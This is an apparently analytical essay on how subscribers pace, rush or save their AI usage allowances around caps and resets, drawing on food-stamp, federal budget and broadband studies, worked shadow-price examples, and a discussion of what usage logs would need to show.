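Shapiro measured what people ate because spending alone could be misleading. A family that does one large shop on the day benefits arrive may still spread the food evenly over the month. Unspent benefits also carried over to the next month, so families did not have to use them before the month ended.

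Ordinary impatience is a poor explanation for such a fall within a single month. Someone who valued each day 1 percent less than the day before would value a dollar a year from now at less than 3 cents today, and few people value next year so little. Shapiro argues that present bias fits better.

The families did not use up their benefits in the first week. A gradual decline of this size is closer to that of the impatient user in the earlier example, whose daily use fell by about 12 percent over the week, than to the pattern of the myopic user, who used up the AI allowance early. Food may not be a fair comparison, though, because people have to eat every day and most families could add some cash of their own when benefits ran low. An AI subscriber who gets carried away on Monday can use half the week's allowance in an afternoon, and on a plan with a hard cap cannot add to it on Friday.

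### Government budgets that expire

American federal agencies face something closer to a hard cap with a reset. Congress gives an agency money for a fiscal year that ends on 30 September, and the agency generally can't make new commitments with whatever is left after that. Liebman and Mahoney (2017), in *Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?*, found that agencies spent 4.9 times as much on contracts in the last week of the year as in an average week before it, which was almost 9 percent of the year's contract spending.

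A rush to spend before the year ends can be wasteful or sensible. An agency may hold money back for an emergency and, if none happens, spend it on good projects that were waiting. To see whether late projects were worse, Liebman and Mahoney compared the government's own quality ratings for large information technology projects. Those started in the last week of the year had roughly two to six times higher odds of a poor rating than those started earlier.

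The Department of Justice is a useful comparison because it could carry over some unused money to spend on information technology in later years. Its technology spending did not surge in the last week of the fiscal year, and the quality of its late projects did not fall. The deadline is therefore a more likely cause of the surge and lower quality at other agencies than, for example, contractors offering worse work in September.

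Projects funded just before a budget expires can be worse than earlier ones and still be worth doing, if the alternative is to let the money expire. The loss is that the same money would have done more good the following year. An AI subscriber loses less, since unused allowance cannot be spent on anything else. A user who makes a low-value request ten minutes before the reset gives up only the time it takes to write it and read the answer, although the provider still has to pay for the computing.

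Two other differences suggest a weaker rush among AI subscribers. An agency may worry that leaving money unspent will lead Congress to cut next year's budget, but Anthropic does not shrink a subscriber's allowance after a quiet week. Agencies also keep lists of projects they would like to fund. A subscriber with no backlog may let the allowance expire, as many of the broadband households did each month.

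### Slowing down, early overuse and late rushes

The evidence that people slow down near a cap is strong. Broadband households and Medicare patients both cut their use before they had to pay the higher price, and the broadband reset and the moving Medicare threshold make coincidence unlikely. The phone customers, by contrast, slowed down little even after heavy use early in the month. Part of the difference is probably due to whether people can see how much they have used. AI subscribers have usage meters, so they are closer to the broadband households.

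People also overuse early, for more than one reason. Shapiro's families ate more at the start of the month than they could sustain, and the phone customers exceeded their allowances because they misjudged how much they would call. Neither group sped up as they neared the limit, and neither did the households or patients. This makes heavy AI use early in the week more plausible than a surge just before the cap.

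The strongest evidence for a late rush comes from federal agencies, which had both leftover money and projects waiting. Broadband households with data to spare used only about 10 percent more on the last day, and Medicare patients near the coverage gap postponed purchases until January. An AI subscriber could resemble any of these groups, depending on how much allowance they have left at the reset and whether they have useful work for it.

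## When AI users have reason to speed up

A subscriber gains nothing by hurrying toward a cap, but can gain by using allowance before it loses its value. That may happen at a scheduled reset, when a change the provider has announced takes effect, or at a free refill the user only suspects is coming.

Most of the public evidence comes from users who describe their own habits on blogs and forums. Their accounts show that the behavior exists but not how common it is, and people who write about their limits probably think about them more than most subscribers do. Anthropic and OpenAI could measure the behavior from their own records but appear not to have published any figures.

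### Leftover allowance before a scheduled reset

In *What's the deal with all the random weekly quota resets for agents*, Woolf (2026) describes trying to use as much of each week's Codex allowance as possible. Woolf, a data scientist who pays $100 a month for the subscription, kept the usage page open and set phone reminders for the exact time of each five-hour and weekly reset. Woolf values a week's allowance at $25, a quarter of the monthly fee, and considers any unused part wasted money.

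The fee is already paid, though, so unused allowance is a loss only if the user had something worth doing with it. In *About Tibo's Resets*, a heavy Codex user writing as zrainbow compares the allowance to a bank's credit line. A company pays the bank to keep money available, and it benefits from being able to borrow even if it never does. Likewise, a subscriber with half the allowance left at the reset may have been paying to have enough for a busy week, even if that week turned out to be quiet.

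Woolf also reports inventing new projects as an excuse to test OpenAI's latest model. These projects were extra use, and there is no sign in the post that Woolf did the following week's work early.

Other heavy users can't speed up before the reset because they have already used up their allowance. *130k Lines of Formal Topology in Two Weeks* (2026) describes a researcher who used coding agents to turn topology into proofs that a computer can check, a job that could use almost any amount of spare allowance. On a $200 plan, the researcher ran out of allowance about half a day before the reset in the first week and three days before it in the second.

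Some users do their heaviest work right after the weekly reset. Vonk (2026), in *Claude Code weekly limits stay 50% higher, now through August 31*, describes this approach, which leaves a full allowance for an agent that may spend two hours working through a body of code. This makes sense for a job that is hard to interrupt. In the seven-day example, the subscriber has 70 units a week and normally uses 10 a day. After three days only 40 units remain, so a job that needs 40 has to start by the fourth morning. A careful planner might therefore use a lot on the first day, just as an impatient user would.

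### Changes announced in advance

Anthropic raised Claude Code's weekly limit by 50 percent on 13 May 2026, at first until 13 July, then repeatedly extended the increase. Anthropic's *Claude Code May–July 2026 weekly limits promotion* (2026) gives the end date as 19 July. Vonk reports a further extension to 19 August, and Anthropic's *Claude Code May–August 2026 weekly limits promotion* (2026) gives 31 August. On 29 August, Anthropic announced that the higher limit would last until 14 September, when a permanent increase of 25 percent over the old standard would replace it. Saini (2026) explains in *Anthropic raises Claude Code weekly limits by 25% for paid plans* that the replacement meant a cut of about 17 percent from the level users had become used to.

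Total use need not have jumped before the cut, even though users had 16 days' notice. Suppose the old standard limit was 56 units a week, the promotion raised it to 84, and the new permanent limit then lowered it to 70. The subscriber in the seven-day example, who wants 84 units a week, would have had none to spare in the last week of the promotion. Doing some of the following week's work early would have meant dropping some of that week's least valuable tasks, and the total would have stayed at 84. As with an ordinary reset, only people with allowance to spare and a heavy week ahead had reason to do more.

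Vonk prepared for the end of the promotion by keeping essential weekly jobs within the standard limit and using the extra allowance for experiments that could wait. With the 31 August deadline approaching, Vonk also intended to check for heavy work worth doing sooner. Repeated extensions weaken the reason to hurry, since a user who had rushed to finish before 13 July would have found the limit just as high the next day.

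An announced reset is a stronger reason to hurry, because it makes everyone's leftover allowance worthless at the same moment. On 1 December, OpenAI said it would reset paid ChatGPT Work and Codex accounts at about 4 p.m. Pacific time the next day, as Faisal reported. Suppose the subscriber in the seven-day example has used 10 units on each of the first three days and has 40 left. On the fourth morning, the provider announces a reset for that night. Saving is now pointless, so the subscriber uses 12 units that day instead of 10.

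The subscriber may also have work to bring forward. The following week's tasks would ideally take 84 units, 14 more than the new allowance, so it is worth doing up to 14 units of that work early. The day's use could then reach 26 units, leaving 14 units of the current allowance to expire. The increase in use depends much more on the backlog than on how much allowance is about to expire.

zrainbow describes this kind of response to an earlier announcement. On 8 August, OpenAI reset the limits for all paid Codex and ChatGPT Work users and promised another reset on the following Monday, so users had about two days to use a week's allowance. One developer asked whether to run projects that he didn't need. zrainbow expects people who can keep agents running to gain most from such announcements, while someone who hasn't opened Codex for days just sees the meter go from 100 percent to 100 percent.

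Announcing a reset also encourages some people to wait. A subscriber who reaches the cap four days before it is due to reset might buy credits to finish an urgent job, but would probably hold off if a free reset were due the next afternoon.

### Refills and changes without notice

OpenAI often resets Codex limits without notice. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads engineering for Codex, usually announces the resets on X. By mid-July 2026, Codex Resets' *Usage Limit Reset Tracker* listed 35 of them, an average of one every 8.9 days. The stated reasons include user milestones, new models and technical faults. Resets come in bunches. Woolf counted six direct resets between 9 and 17 July, while the longest gap between resets was 67.7 days.

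Anthropic has also used resets to make up for faults. In February, it reset limits for all Claude Code users after a bug used up their allowances too quickly, according to PiunikaWeb (2026).

Surprises can also make saved allowance worth less. Gupta (2026) reports in *OpenAI fixed Codex's friendliest bug and the meter stays a black box* that OpenAI told users in November it had been undercounting the usage from some requests to its GPT-6.2 models. Faisal says that users of GPT-6.2 Astra then reached their limits up to 40 percent faster. At that rate, 20 units saved for later in the week would cover only as much work as about 14 units did before.

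In October, Sottiaux promised either a product improvement or a reset every day for 28 days. Codex Resets' *Tibo’s 28-day challenge* lists five general resets and one banked reset in the first 13 days. OpenAI had also suspended the five-hour limit for six weeks in the summer, according to Notebookcheck's *OpenAI abruptly restores harsh 5-hour Codex and Work limits for ChatGPT Plus*.

| Date | Change | Notice | Source |
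|---|---|---|---|
| 28 August 2025 | Anthropic adds a weekly limit | One month | Vonk |
| Late February 2026 | Anthropic resets Claude Code after a bug | None | PiunikaWeb |
| 6 May | Anthropic doubles Claude Code's five-hour limit | None | Vonk |
| 13 May | Claude Code's weekly limit rises by 50 percent | End date given, then moved four times | Vonk, Saini |
| 9–17 July | OpenAI resets Codex six times and grants two banked resets | Little or none | Woolf |
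| 13 July–25 August | OpenAI suspends the five-hour limit on Plus | One day before it returns | Notebookcheck |
| 8 and 10 August | OpenAI resets Codex and promises a second reset | None, then two days | zrainbow |
| 14 September | Claude Code's weekly limit falls by 17 percent | 16 days | Saini |
| 6–17 October | OpenAI resets Codex five times and grants one banked reset | Users know a reset is possible each day | Codex Resets |
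| Late November | OpenAI corrects its count of GPT-6.2 use | Little or none | Faisal |
| 2 December | OpenAI resets paid Codex and ChatGPT Work accounts | One day | Faisal |

### Saving when a refill may come

The chance of a free refill makes saving less worthwhile. If the refill comes tonight, the user will have a full allowance tomorrow whether or not they saved any today.

Suppose the subscriber in the seven-day example thinks there is a one-in-nine chance of a reset each night, roughly the average rate on the Codex tracker. A unit saved today has an eight-in-nine chance of being useful tomorrow. The subscriber should therefore use allowance today until the next unit is worth only eight-ninths of what it would be worth tomorrow:

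today's shadow price = (1 − 1/9) × tomorrow's shadow price.

As long as no reset comes, the shadow price grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 1/9), or 1.125, each day. If it starts at *p*, the seven daily prices add up to about 10.25*p*. Daily use is 12 minus the shadow price, so the week's use is 84 − 10.25*p*, which equals the allowance of 70 when *p* is about $1.37. The subscriber uses 10.6 units on the first day. By the seventh, the shadow price has risen to $2.77 and use has fallen to 9.2.

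The table compares this with a week without surprise resets and with the rate in the first 13 days of October, when there were five.

| Chance of a reset each night | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 | Day 5 | Day 6 | Day 7 | Chance of reaching day 7 without one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| 1 in 9 | 10.6 | 10.5 | 10.3 | 10.1 | 9.8 | 9.5 | 9.2 | 49% |
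| 5 in 13 | 11.7 | 11.5 | 11.2 | 10.7 | 9.9 | 8.6 | 6.4 | 5% |

At one in nine, the subscriber uses only about 6 percent more than usual on the first day. At the October rate, the subscriber's first few days look much like those of a myopic user, who uses 12 units a day. The one-in-nine row is also almost identical to the impatient user's row in the earlier table, where daily use fell from 10.6 units to 9.3, so expecting a refill can lead to nearly the same behavior as caring less about the future.

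One in nine is probably too high as an average for direct resets, because the tracker's total includes grants of banked resets. But an attentive user can sometimes guess that the odds are much better. Before the release of GPT-5.6, Woolf considered using up the whole allowance on the older model in the hope of a reset to mark the launch, but decided against it. The reset did happen.

Many subscribers don't know about surprise resets, and some misunderstand them. A new Codex user quoted in *The “Free” Non-Banked Codex Reset May Have Reduced My Total Usage*, a discussion on OpenAI's forum, kept seeing the meter return to 100 percent, wrongly assumed that it did so every day, and used up the whole week's allowance in one day. The plan made sense given that belief, because the shadow price of usage is zero for someone who is certain of a refill that night.

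### Who gains from a free reset

A free reset can also delay the next scheduled one. zrainbow separates these two effects: the reset tops up the current allowance, and it moves the date of the next refill. For someone who works steadily and would use every unit sooner or later, the net gain, as a share of a week's allowance, is

share of the allowance restored − days of delay ÷ 7.

Surprise resets favor subscribers who use their allowance quickly. Suppose a subscriber with a weekly allowance of 70 units has used 10 units a day for three days when a reset occurs. The reset restores 30 units, but it also moves the next refill from four days away to seven, and that three-day delay loses them 30 units. A subscriber who paces their use evenly therefore gains nothing in the long run. One who has already used all 70 units gains a net 40, and one who has more than 40 units left loses.

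The user who started the forum discussion had 77 percent left on 14 July and a reset due on 19 July. On 15 July, OpenAI restored the allowance to 100 percent but moved the next reset to 21 July. If the user had done little work in between, the restoration added about 23 percent of a week's allowance, while the two-day delay took away 29 percent. The user also noted that a later reset would move from 9 to 11 August, and the subscription ended on the 10th. The user would therefore lose a whole refill, but would have had only about a day to use it.

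Another subscriber in the same discussion put the loss at €46 a month, a fifth of the €230 fee. That seems too high for any one reset. The latest reset raised the remaining allowance from 98 to 100 percent and moved the next reset date by two days. By the formula, someone who used their full allowance would lose about a quarter of a week's allowance, worth roughly €14 of the fee. Several such resets in a month could add up to the subscriber's figure.

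zrainbow objects to this kind of arithmetic because few people do a seventh of their work each day. Suppose a subscriber has a full allowance and a reset due on day 3, and a free reset moves that date to day 7. If two jobs that each need 80 percent of the allowance arrive on days 2 and 4, only the old schedule has room for both. If they arrive on days 6 and 8, only the new one does. The formula is a fair guide for someone who runs agents constantly, but for people who work in bursts the dates can matter more than the total.

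People replying in the forum discussion said that OpenAI had deployed a fix, but under OpenAI's current rules, free resets can still change the date of the next refill.

Resets were so frequent after GPT-5.6 came out that Woolf had at least half of the weekly allowance left at nearly every one, which felt like wasting about $12 each time. Woolf began urgently looking for new ideas to use up the allowance before the next reset. More frequent resets could also reduce what OpenAI earns, since Woolf considered going back to the $20 plan.

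### Five-hour limits inside weekly ones

On plans with both a five-hour and a weekly limit, the full shadow price of a request is the sum of the shadow prices of the two allowances. A subscriber can be short of one allowance while having plenty of the other.

When a five-hour period ends, the unused part of its allowance disappears, but the user's weekly allowance stays the same. Someone who usually runs out of weekly allowance before the week ends loses little when a five-hour allowance expires, because they can use what remains of the weekly allowance on another day. Someone who hits the five-hour limit every afternoon but always has weekly allowance left over does lose something, and so has reason to use up each five-hour allowance before it resets.

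The shorter limit also makes a last-minute rush harder. Suppose a subscriber has 30 weekly units left but can use only 8 in each five-hour period. Using all 30 takes four periods, so the subscriber has to start the first at least 15 hours before the weekly reset. Someone who remembers on the last evening can use only 8 units, or 16 if one period ends during the evening.

OpenAI suspended its five-hour limit from 13 July to 25 August. According to 9to5Mac, Sottiaux said the limit had to return partly because it smooths the load on OpenAI's computers, which lets the company keep weekly allowances generous. In a statement quoted by tbreak, he also said that Plus subscribers, many of them casual or new users, were accidentally using up their allowances. His remark about Plus subscribers fits the idea that a short limit helps people who don't plan ahead. It is the closest thing to provider evidence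 on the subject, but OpenAI gave no numbers and had its own reasons for wanting the limit back.

A full weekly allowance is also worth less to someone who can use it only in small pieces. When the five-hour limit returned, spwa4 complained in *OpenAI brings back 5 hour limit for plus and business standard users* that resets had become much less valuable.

Claude's five-hour period starts with the user's first message, so some people send one before they start work. The instructions for *claude-warmup*, a small program by vdsmon, explain how this helps. A programmer who starts at 8:30 a.m. and uses up the allowance by 11:00 has to wait until 1:00 p.m., because in vdsmon's experience the period counts from the start of the clock hour. If the program sends "hi" to Claude at 6:15, the first period runs from 6:00 to 11:00. The programmer then gets a new allowance just as the old one runs out and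 another at 4:00 p.m., so the working day includes three allowances instead of two.

Other people do this by hand. In *Incredibly cheap trick to “shorten” your Claude 5-hour window*, Moraru recommends sending "Hi" from a phone before starting work, and reports having done it for months. The program *autoqq* sends these messages automatically to Claude Code and Codex. Such tools show that some users mind the wait enough to plan around it, but we can't tell from them how many do.

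Starting the period early doesn't increase the weekly allowance. Someone with weekly allowance to spare can get more done each day, but someone who already uses it all may run out on Thursday instead of Friday. Codex's weekly period also starts with a request, so after a surprise reset Woolf sent a prompt just to start it.

Anthropic has also encouraged people to move work to a different time of day. In March 2026, it temporarily doubled usage limits outside peak hours, according to PiunikaWeb (2026). A subscriber who could leave an agent running in the evening had reason to wait until then, even if they had plenty of allowance left in the afternoon.

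### When to use a banked reset

In June 2026, OpenAI introduced banked resets, which let users choose when to refill their allowance and restart the week. According to the forum discussion *Flexible Rate Limit Resets for Codex*, users who had planned their work carefully had complained that surprise resets could leave them worse off.

The formula for surprise resets also shows when a steady, heavy user should use a banked one. If the user runs out four days before the next refill, the reset restores all 70 units but delays that refill by three days, which takes away 30, for a net gain of 40. If the user has half the allowance left with three days to go, the reset restores 35 units but the four-day delay takes away 40, for a net loss of 5. The user gains from a reset only when the share of the allowance left is smaller than the share of the week left.

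The best time to use a banked reset is right after running out early in a busy week. In an ordinary week, a subscriber who used 12 units a day would run out a little over a day before the scheduled reset, so using the banked one then would gain only about 12 units. If each day's work would ideally take 20 units, the allowance would last three and a half days, and the reset would gain 35 units. It is therefore usually worth saving a banked reset for a heavy week. A paid reset also restarts the week, but OpenAI applies it immediately, so it is normally better to buy one only after the allowance has run out.

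A banked reset weakens the rush that surprise resets cause, because the user doesn't lose the reset by having a quiet day. It also makes running out less of a problem, so the user has less reason to save ordinary allowance. This should raise use somewhat throughout the week, without a sharp rise on any one day.

Users also have reason to rush when a banked reset is about to expire. Banked resets that users earn by referring friends generally expire after 30 days, according to OpenAI, and Woolf reports the same limit for those granted in July. A reset restores whatever the user has already spent, so on the last evening someone with a backlog has reason to run the allowance down before redeeming it. A user who has saved most of the allowance may do better to let the reset expire. OpenAI granted a banked reset to all users on 13 July, so many of these resets would have expired around 12 August,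 perhaps causing a simultaneous rush among people whose ordinary weeks ended on different days.

A possible general reset is another reason to save a banked one. In OpenAI's example, a user redeems a banked reset at 10:00 and uses 5 percent of the new allowance. If a general reset arrives at 10:30, it restores only that 5 percent, and OpenAI doesn't return the banked reset. A subscriber who ran out on 1 December, after OpenAI had announced the next day's reset, would have done better to wait unless the work was urgent.

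Codex can also redeem banked resets for users who allow it, once no more than 10 percent of the five-hour or weekly allowance remains. This threshold prevents people from wasting a reset on a nearly full allowance, but not from using one just before a scheduled refill. Using resets often can also cause trouble later. One subscriber on the forum had used several, each of which delayed the next refill, and began a new paid month with no Codex allowance.

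Users who follow these events seem to prefer resets they can save. In votes on the October challenge, 97 percent applauded the banked reset, compared with 80 to 94 percent for the five general resets. The few thousand voters chose to respond and are not typical subscribers, but most of them welcomed the resets that Woolf and others found disruptive.

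## What these responses would look like in usage records

Usage records could show how many people rush to use their allowance before a reset or wait until after it, if each request were logged with the person's remaining allowance. Without that information, a long job started at 11 p.m. may be a rush to use an allowance that expires at midnight, or the habit of someone who always works late.

### The fields an analyst needs

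Companies can set Claude Code to send them records of how their employees use it, in a format that Anthropic's *Monitoring* describes. The table compares these records with what an analyst would need.

| Field | What it helps to tell apart | In Claude Code's export |
|---|---|---|
| Time of the request | A rush before a reset and ordinary evening work | Yes |
| Tokens by type | New work and a long conversation that the model rereads | Yes: input, output, and text written to or read from a cache |
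| Model | Less work and the same work on a cheaper model | Yes, with the effort setting |
| Allowance charged | A change in use and a change in how the provider counts it | No, only an estimated cost in dollars |
| Allowance left | Slowing down because of the cap and a quiet day | No |
| Next reset | A last-day rush and a busy Thursday | No |
| Refused requests | No demand and blocked demand | Yes, as errors with a status code and the number of attempts |
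| Whether the user checked the meter | Deliberate pacing and coincidence | Partly: the names of built-in commands the user types |
| Person or automated job | A decision and a schedule | Partly: how the session started (off by default) and whether a subagent sent the request |

On the user's own computer, Claude Code passes the percentages of the allowance used and the reset times to the script that draws its status bar, according to *how to display context and 5h 7d limits*. The script could save these figures to a file, and an analyst could match them to requests by time.

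The status bar also makes it harder to tell which users checked their allowance. The setup in *claude code statusline* (2026) keeps a reading such as "5h:42% 7d:18%" on screen, so a user can follow it closely without typing a command that the log would record.

*Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (Sasidharan, Manoharan and colleagues, 2026) describes a fuller record at PayPal, where more than 12,000 developers use over 100 models through one gateway. The gateway logs the caller, model, token counts, cost and outcome of every request, including refused ones. With each answer, it also reports how much the person has used of the limit they are closest to reaching, and when that limit resets.

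PayPal typically emails people at 90 percent of a budget and blocks them at 100 percent, so an analyst would also need to know when those emails were sent. A drop in use at 91 percent could come from someone who had just read the email but had never looked at the meter.

An earlier version of PayPal's record silently lost rows when its queue filled up or a user disconnected early. A queue is most likely to fill when traffic is heaviest, so losses like these could hide a rush before a reset.

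Analysts have to count days from each account's reset, because accounts don't all reset on the same day. Even if every user rushed to use up their allowance on the last day before their reset, the extra use would be spread across the calendar week.

Jobs that run across a reset cause a smaller problem. PayPal's gateway records an answer's tokens when the answer ends, so an answer that starts before a reset and ends after it counts as use after the reset. Gomes also mentions failed calls that consume tokens but reach the billing system late.

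### Patterns to look for

The next table describes what five kinds of user would do under a weekly allowance with a hard cap. "Usual" means the same person's average on similar days.

| User | Use near the cap | Use in the last day | Use just after the reset | Models and tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pacing | Slows after a heavy start, before any refusal | About usual, or a little more if allowance is left | Rises if the week ended close to the cap | Lighter models and fewer optional tasks when allowance is short |
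| Myopic | No change until the first refusal | Little or none after a heavy week | Straight back to the full rate | Same mix throughout, with minor tasks on the strongest model even when little is left |
| Slack before the reset | Gets there only at the end, if at all | Jumps | Below usual if the work came from the following week, otherwise unchanged | More long agent jobs and backlog work |
| Exhausted | Stops at the cap | None, though there may be refused requests or purchases | Jumps if work was waiting | Free or weaker models until the reset, then postponed jobs |
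| Indifferent | Never gets close | Usual | Usual | No link to the allowance left |

One person can fit different rows in different weeks. A myopic user with a lot to do runs out of allowance before the reset, but a careful planner can too if their website goes down on the sixth day. Their records look alike after that, so an analyst has to compare the days before they ran out. A pacing user can also end the week with unused allowance after saving it for a busy day that turned out quiet.

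Some responses to a cap don't change the number of requests. In *130k Lines of Formal Topology in Two Weeks*, the researcher set the model's reasoning effort to high instead of extra high because even high used up the weekly limit in less than a week. Usage records would show this response only in the effort field.

### The same total with opposite timing

Suppose two invented users, Ana and Ben, each have 70 units a week under a hard cap.

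| Day | Ana: used | Ana: left | Ana: refused requests | Ben: used | Ben: left | Ben: used by automated jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 52 | 0 | 4 | 66 | 0 |
| 2 | 17 | 35 | 0 | 5 | 61 | 0 |
| 3 | 16 | 19 | 0 | 5 | 56 | 0 |
| 4 | 13 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 50 | 0 |
| 5 | 6 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 44 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 14 | 30 | 9 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 30 | 0 | 25 |
| **Total** | **70** | | **10** | **70** | | **34** |
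| Day 1 of the next week | 22 | 48 | 0 | 1 | 69 | 0 |

In a weekly report, Ana and Ben would look identical, both at their limit. But Ana used 73 percent of her allowance in the first three days and had none left for the last two. Ben still had 63 percent left after five days, then used most of it on automated jobs.

Averaging the two users' daily use produces a pattern that neither of them followed. The average starts at 11 units a day, dips to 6 on the fifth day and jumps to 15 on the seventh.

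Ana's use fell from 16 to 13 units on the fourth day, while she still had allowance left. She may have started pacing or had less to do. Pacing would be more likely if she had opened the meter that morning and moved her small questions to a lighter model. The fall to 6 on the fifth day doesn't help distinguish between the two explanations, because she had only 6 units left.

On the first day after the reset, Ana used 22 units, 4 more than on the first day of the previous week, which suggests she had postponed some work until the reset. The evidence would be stronger if the extra tasks matched requests the service had refused.

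Ben used 1 unit instead of 4, so perhaps 3 of his 34 automated units replaced work he would have done that day. The other 31 could be extra use or work he would have done later in the week. As with the January dip in medical spending, an analyst would need several more days of records to tell which.

### Demand that a hard cap hides

Ana may still have wanted to use the service on the last two days, when her record shows zeros. Her demand for the week was at least 70 units, but the record doesn't show how much higher it was, a limitation statisticians call censoring.

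Gomes simulated the error that censoring causes by drawing 50,000 amounts of use from a lognormal distribution, in which most amounts are modest and a few are very large. The logarithms of these amounts follow a bell curve with a center of 2.6 and a spread of 1.3. Gomes then estimated the center and spread without allowing for the cap.

| Share of amounts above the cap | Error in the center | Error in the spread |
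|---|---|---|
| 5% | −5.5% | −10.2% |
| 20% | −17.7% | −24.0% |
| 40% | −32.1% | −35.4% |

These errors are in logarithms, so they look smaller than they are. The true values give an average amount of about 31 units, with one amount in a hundred above 277. The estimates at 20 percent censoring imply an average of about 14, with one in a hundred above 85.

Errors of this size match those from dropping the capped amounts. If an analyst instead kept them but treated the cap as the true demand, the errors at 20 percent censoring would shrink to about −6 and −17 percent.

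A censored-data model, often called a Tobit model, does better by treating the two groups differently. For each user who stopped below the cap *K*, the analyst uses the probability density of the amount recorded, *f*(*x*). For each user at the cap, the analyst uses the probability of wanting at least that much, 1 − *F*(*K*). The best estimates of the center and spread are those that maximize

(product of *f*(*x*) for users below the cap) × (product of 1 − *F*(*K*) for users at the cap).

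This method recovered both numbers to within 1 percent in Gomes's simulation.

The method would probably do worse on real records. The simulated demand really was lognormal, but nobody knows the shape of demand above a real cap. The method also assumes that people below the cap used as much as they wanted. The careful subscriber in the earlier two-day example held back and never reached the cap when the second day was quiet. The method would treat the 16 units used as the subscriber's full demand, although they would ideally have used 20.

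PayPal's records could help with this. According to Sasidharan and colleagues, the company first runs new limits in "shadow mode", in which the gateway calculates how much of the limit each person has used but blocks no one. Analysts can then see how far people exceed the future limit, although some users may already be holding back because they can see the figures too.

A hard cap also makes users pile up at exactly the cap, even if nobody responds to it. Suppose the first of 100 myopic users wants 1 unit, the second wants 2, and so on up to 100. With a cap of 70, the 31 users who want 70 or more all finish at 70. A chart would show a tall spike there, even though none of them sped up, slowed down or needed to know about the cap. A cluster at the cap is more informative when users can pay to continue, because stopping is then a choice.

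### Allowance units and refused requests

A user can use more tokens but less of their allowance, or the reverse. Gomes points out that Anthropic measures its weekly cap in its own unit, which depends on both tokens and the model, so outsiders can only estimate it.

The 22,000-token task described earlier, for example, uses 7.5 credits on GPT-6 Astra and 0.16 on GPT-5.6 Luna. Suppose someone does ten such tasks on Astra one day, then four on Astra and sixteen on Luna the next. They do twice as many tasks on the second day, so their tokens double from 220,000 to 440,000, but their credit use falls from 75 to about 33.

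The weights can also change. When OpenAI corrected its count of GPT-6.2 use in November, a chart of allowance used would have jumped even if everyone had done the same work as before. PayPal's gateway stores each request's token counts along with its cost at the time, so an analyst could recalculate the cost of old requests at new rates.

Total tokens can mislead too, because a coding agent may reread the same files and conversation at every step. Rereading text from a cache costs less than processing it again. On PayPal's best coding workloads, up to 96 percent of cache lookups succeeded. A long conversation can therefore add many tokens but little cost.

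The number of refused requests is a poor measure of the demand a cap hides, because it depends on whether a person or a script is sending them. A person may try twice and stop, while a script that retries every minute for four days would produce 5,760 refusals for one job.

A refusal does not always mean that the allowance has run out. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists limits on how many requests and tokens API customers can send per minute. Anthropic can also refuse API requests when a customer's use rises sharply, even if the customer is below those limits. To count a refusal as a cap hit, an analyst needs to know that no allowance was left.

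The date each limit took effect also matters. A new budget at PayPal applies immediately to everything a person has already spent in the current period. If the company skips shadow mode, the budget can block someone who had no limit to plan around the day before.

### Use that moves elsewhere

Use that disappears from one log may have moved to another. Anthropic exports records from Cowork, an agent in Claude's desktop app, separately from Claude Code's, so a company that collects only the Claude Code records would miss an employee's switch between the two.

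The meter can help here if both products draw on the same allowance. If the remaining allowance falls by ten percentage points in an afternoon, but the requests in the Claude Code log account for only two, the other eight must have gone to another Claude product.

The subscription meter won't show requests that go through a paid API account. Gomes cites a Claude Max subscriber who ran up about $1,800 of use at API prices in two days because a wrong setting sent requests through a paid key instead of the subscription. The subscription's records could have shown little use on those days.

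Some plans let people keep using the service without drawing on their allowance. *From Tokens to Credits to Outcomes* (2026) gives the example of Midjourney, an image generator that combines a quota of fast computing time with an unmetered "Relax Mode". A chart of quota used would stop rising at the cap even if the subscriber kept making images in Relax Mode.

Switching to a rival is harder to detect, since Anthropic can't see someone's ChatGPT account. A company gateway can record use of both services. At PayPal, a budget for one family of models blocks only that family, so a developer who uses it up can switch to another, and the same record includes both. The company still won't see use on an employee's personal account.

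Subscribers can also cancel. Gomes expects people who hit the cap to be more likely to do so, which would lower average use per subscriber. Suppose nine subscribers use 20 units a week and one uses 70, for an average of 25. If the heavy user leaves, the average falls by a fifth to 20, even though the other nine use as much as before. An analyst can avoid mistaking cancellations for reduced use by following the same accounts over time and counting cancellations separately.

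### Two published examples

People have published very few time-stamped records of use under a cap. One partial example is the hourly cost log in *130k Lines of Formal Topology in Two Weeks*. The researcher kept a coding agent running day and night and used a separate tool to estimate what its work would have cost at API prices.

The running total of costs rises from $1,918 in the first hour to $2,576 in hour 51, stays there through hour 56, then drops to $475. The flat stretch is much more likely to be a stalled session than a cap, although the pattern resembles an allowance running out and then resetting. A running total of past costs should not fall when an allowance refills. The paper says the log includes a restart. The agent's session had grown too large to continue, so the researcher replaced the session file with an older, smaller copy, which probably explains the lower total. The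 paper reports the researcher's actual cap hits separately.

In the same log, the total grew by less than $5 an hour from hour 20 to hour 28, compared with about $15 an hour before that. This could look like pacing, but a script was sending the agent the same prompt whenever its screen had not changed for 60 seconds, so nobody needed to decide each hour whether to continue. The paper doesn't explain the slowdown or a jump of $83 between hours 60 and 61, which could be a burst of work or several missed readings.

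Pitkäranta (2025), in *NordDRG AI Benchmark for Large Language Models*, describes hitting a usage cap but gives no hourly figures. The study tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on the rules that Nordic hospitals use to classify patients for payment. Pitkäranta used ordinary consumer subscriptions, ran out of allowance for Anthropic's models partway through a set of 13 questions, and had to finish in batches over a couple of days. The same questions ran without interruption on OpenAI's and Google's models.

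Anthropic's records would contain bursts of use, gaps and more use after each reset. From these records alone, an analyst might conclude that the person liked to work in short sessions. With the other two companies' records as well, the analyst could see that the same person had finished the same job without a break wherever the allowance was large enough.

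## How to identify the response

A subscriber with little allowance left has usually had a busy week, and a busy week affects later use whether or not there is a cap. For example, a myopic user with 70 units a week might want 14 units a day in a busy week and 6 in a quiet one. After four days, the user has 14 units left in the busy week and 46 in the quiet one. On the fifth day, the user takes 14 units in the busy week and 6 in the quiet one. A chart of daily use against remaining allowance would show higher use closer to the cap, even though this user kept a constant pace within each week.

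The opposite error is also possible. If the busy project ends after four days, use falls on the fifth, and an analyst could mistake the fall for pacing.

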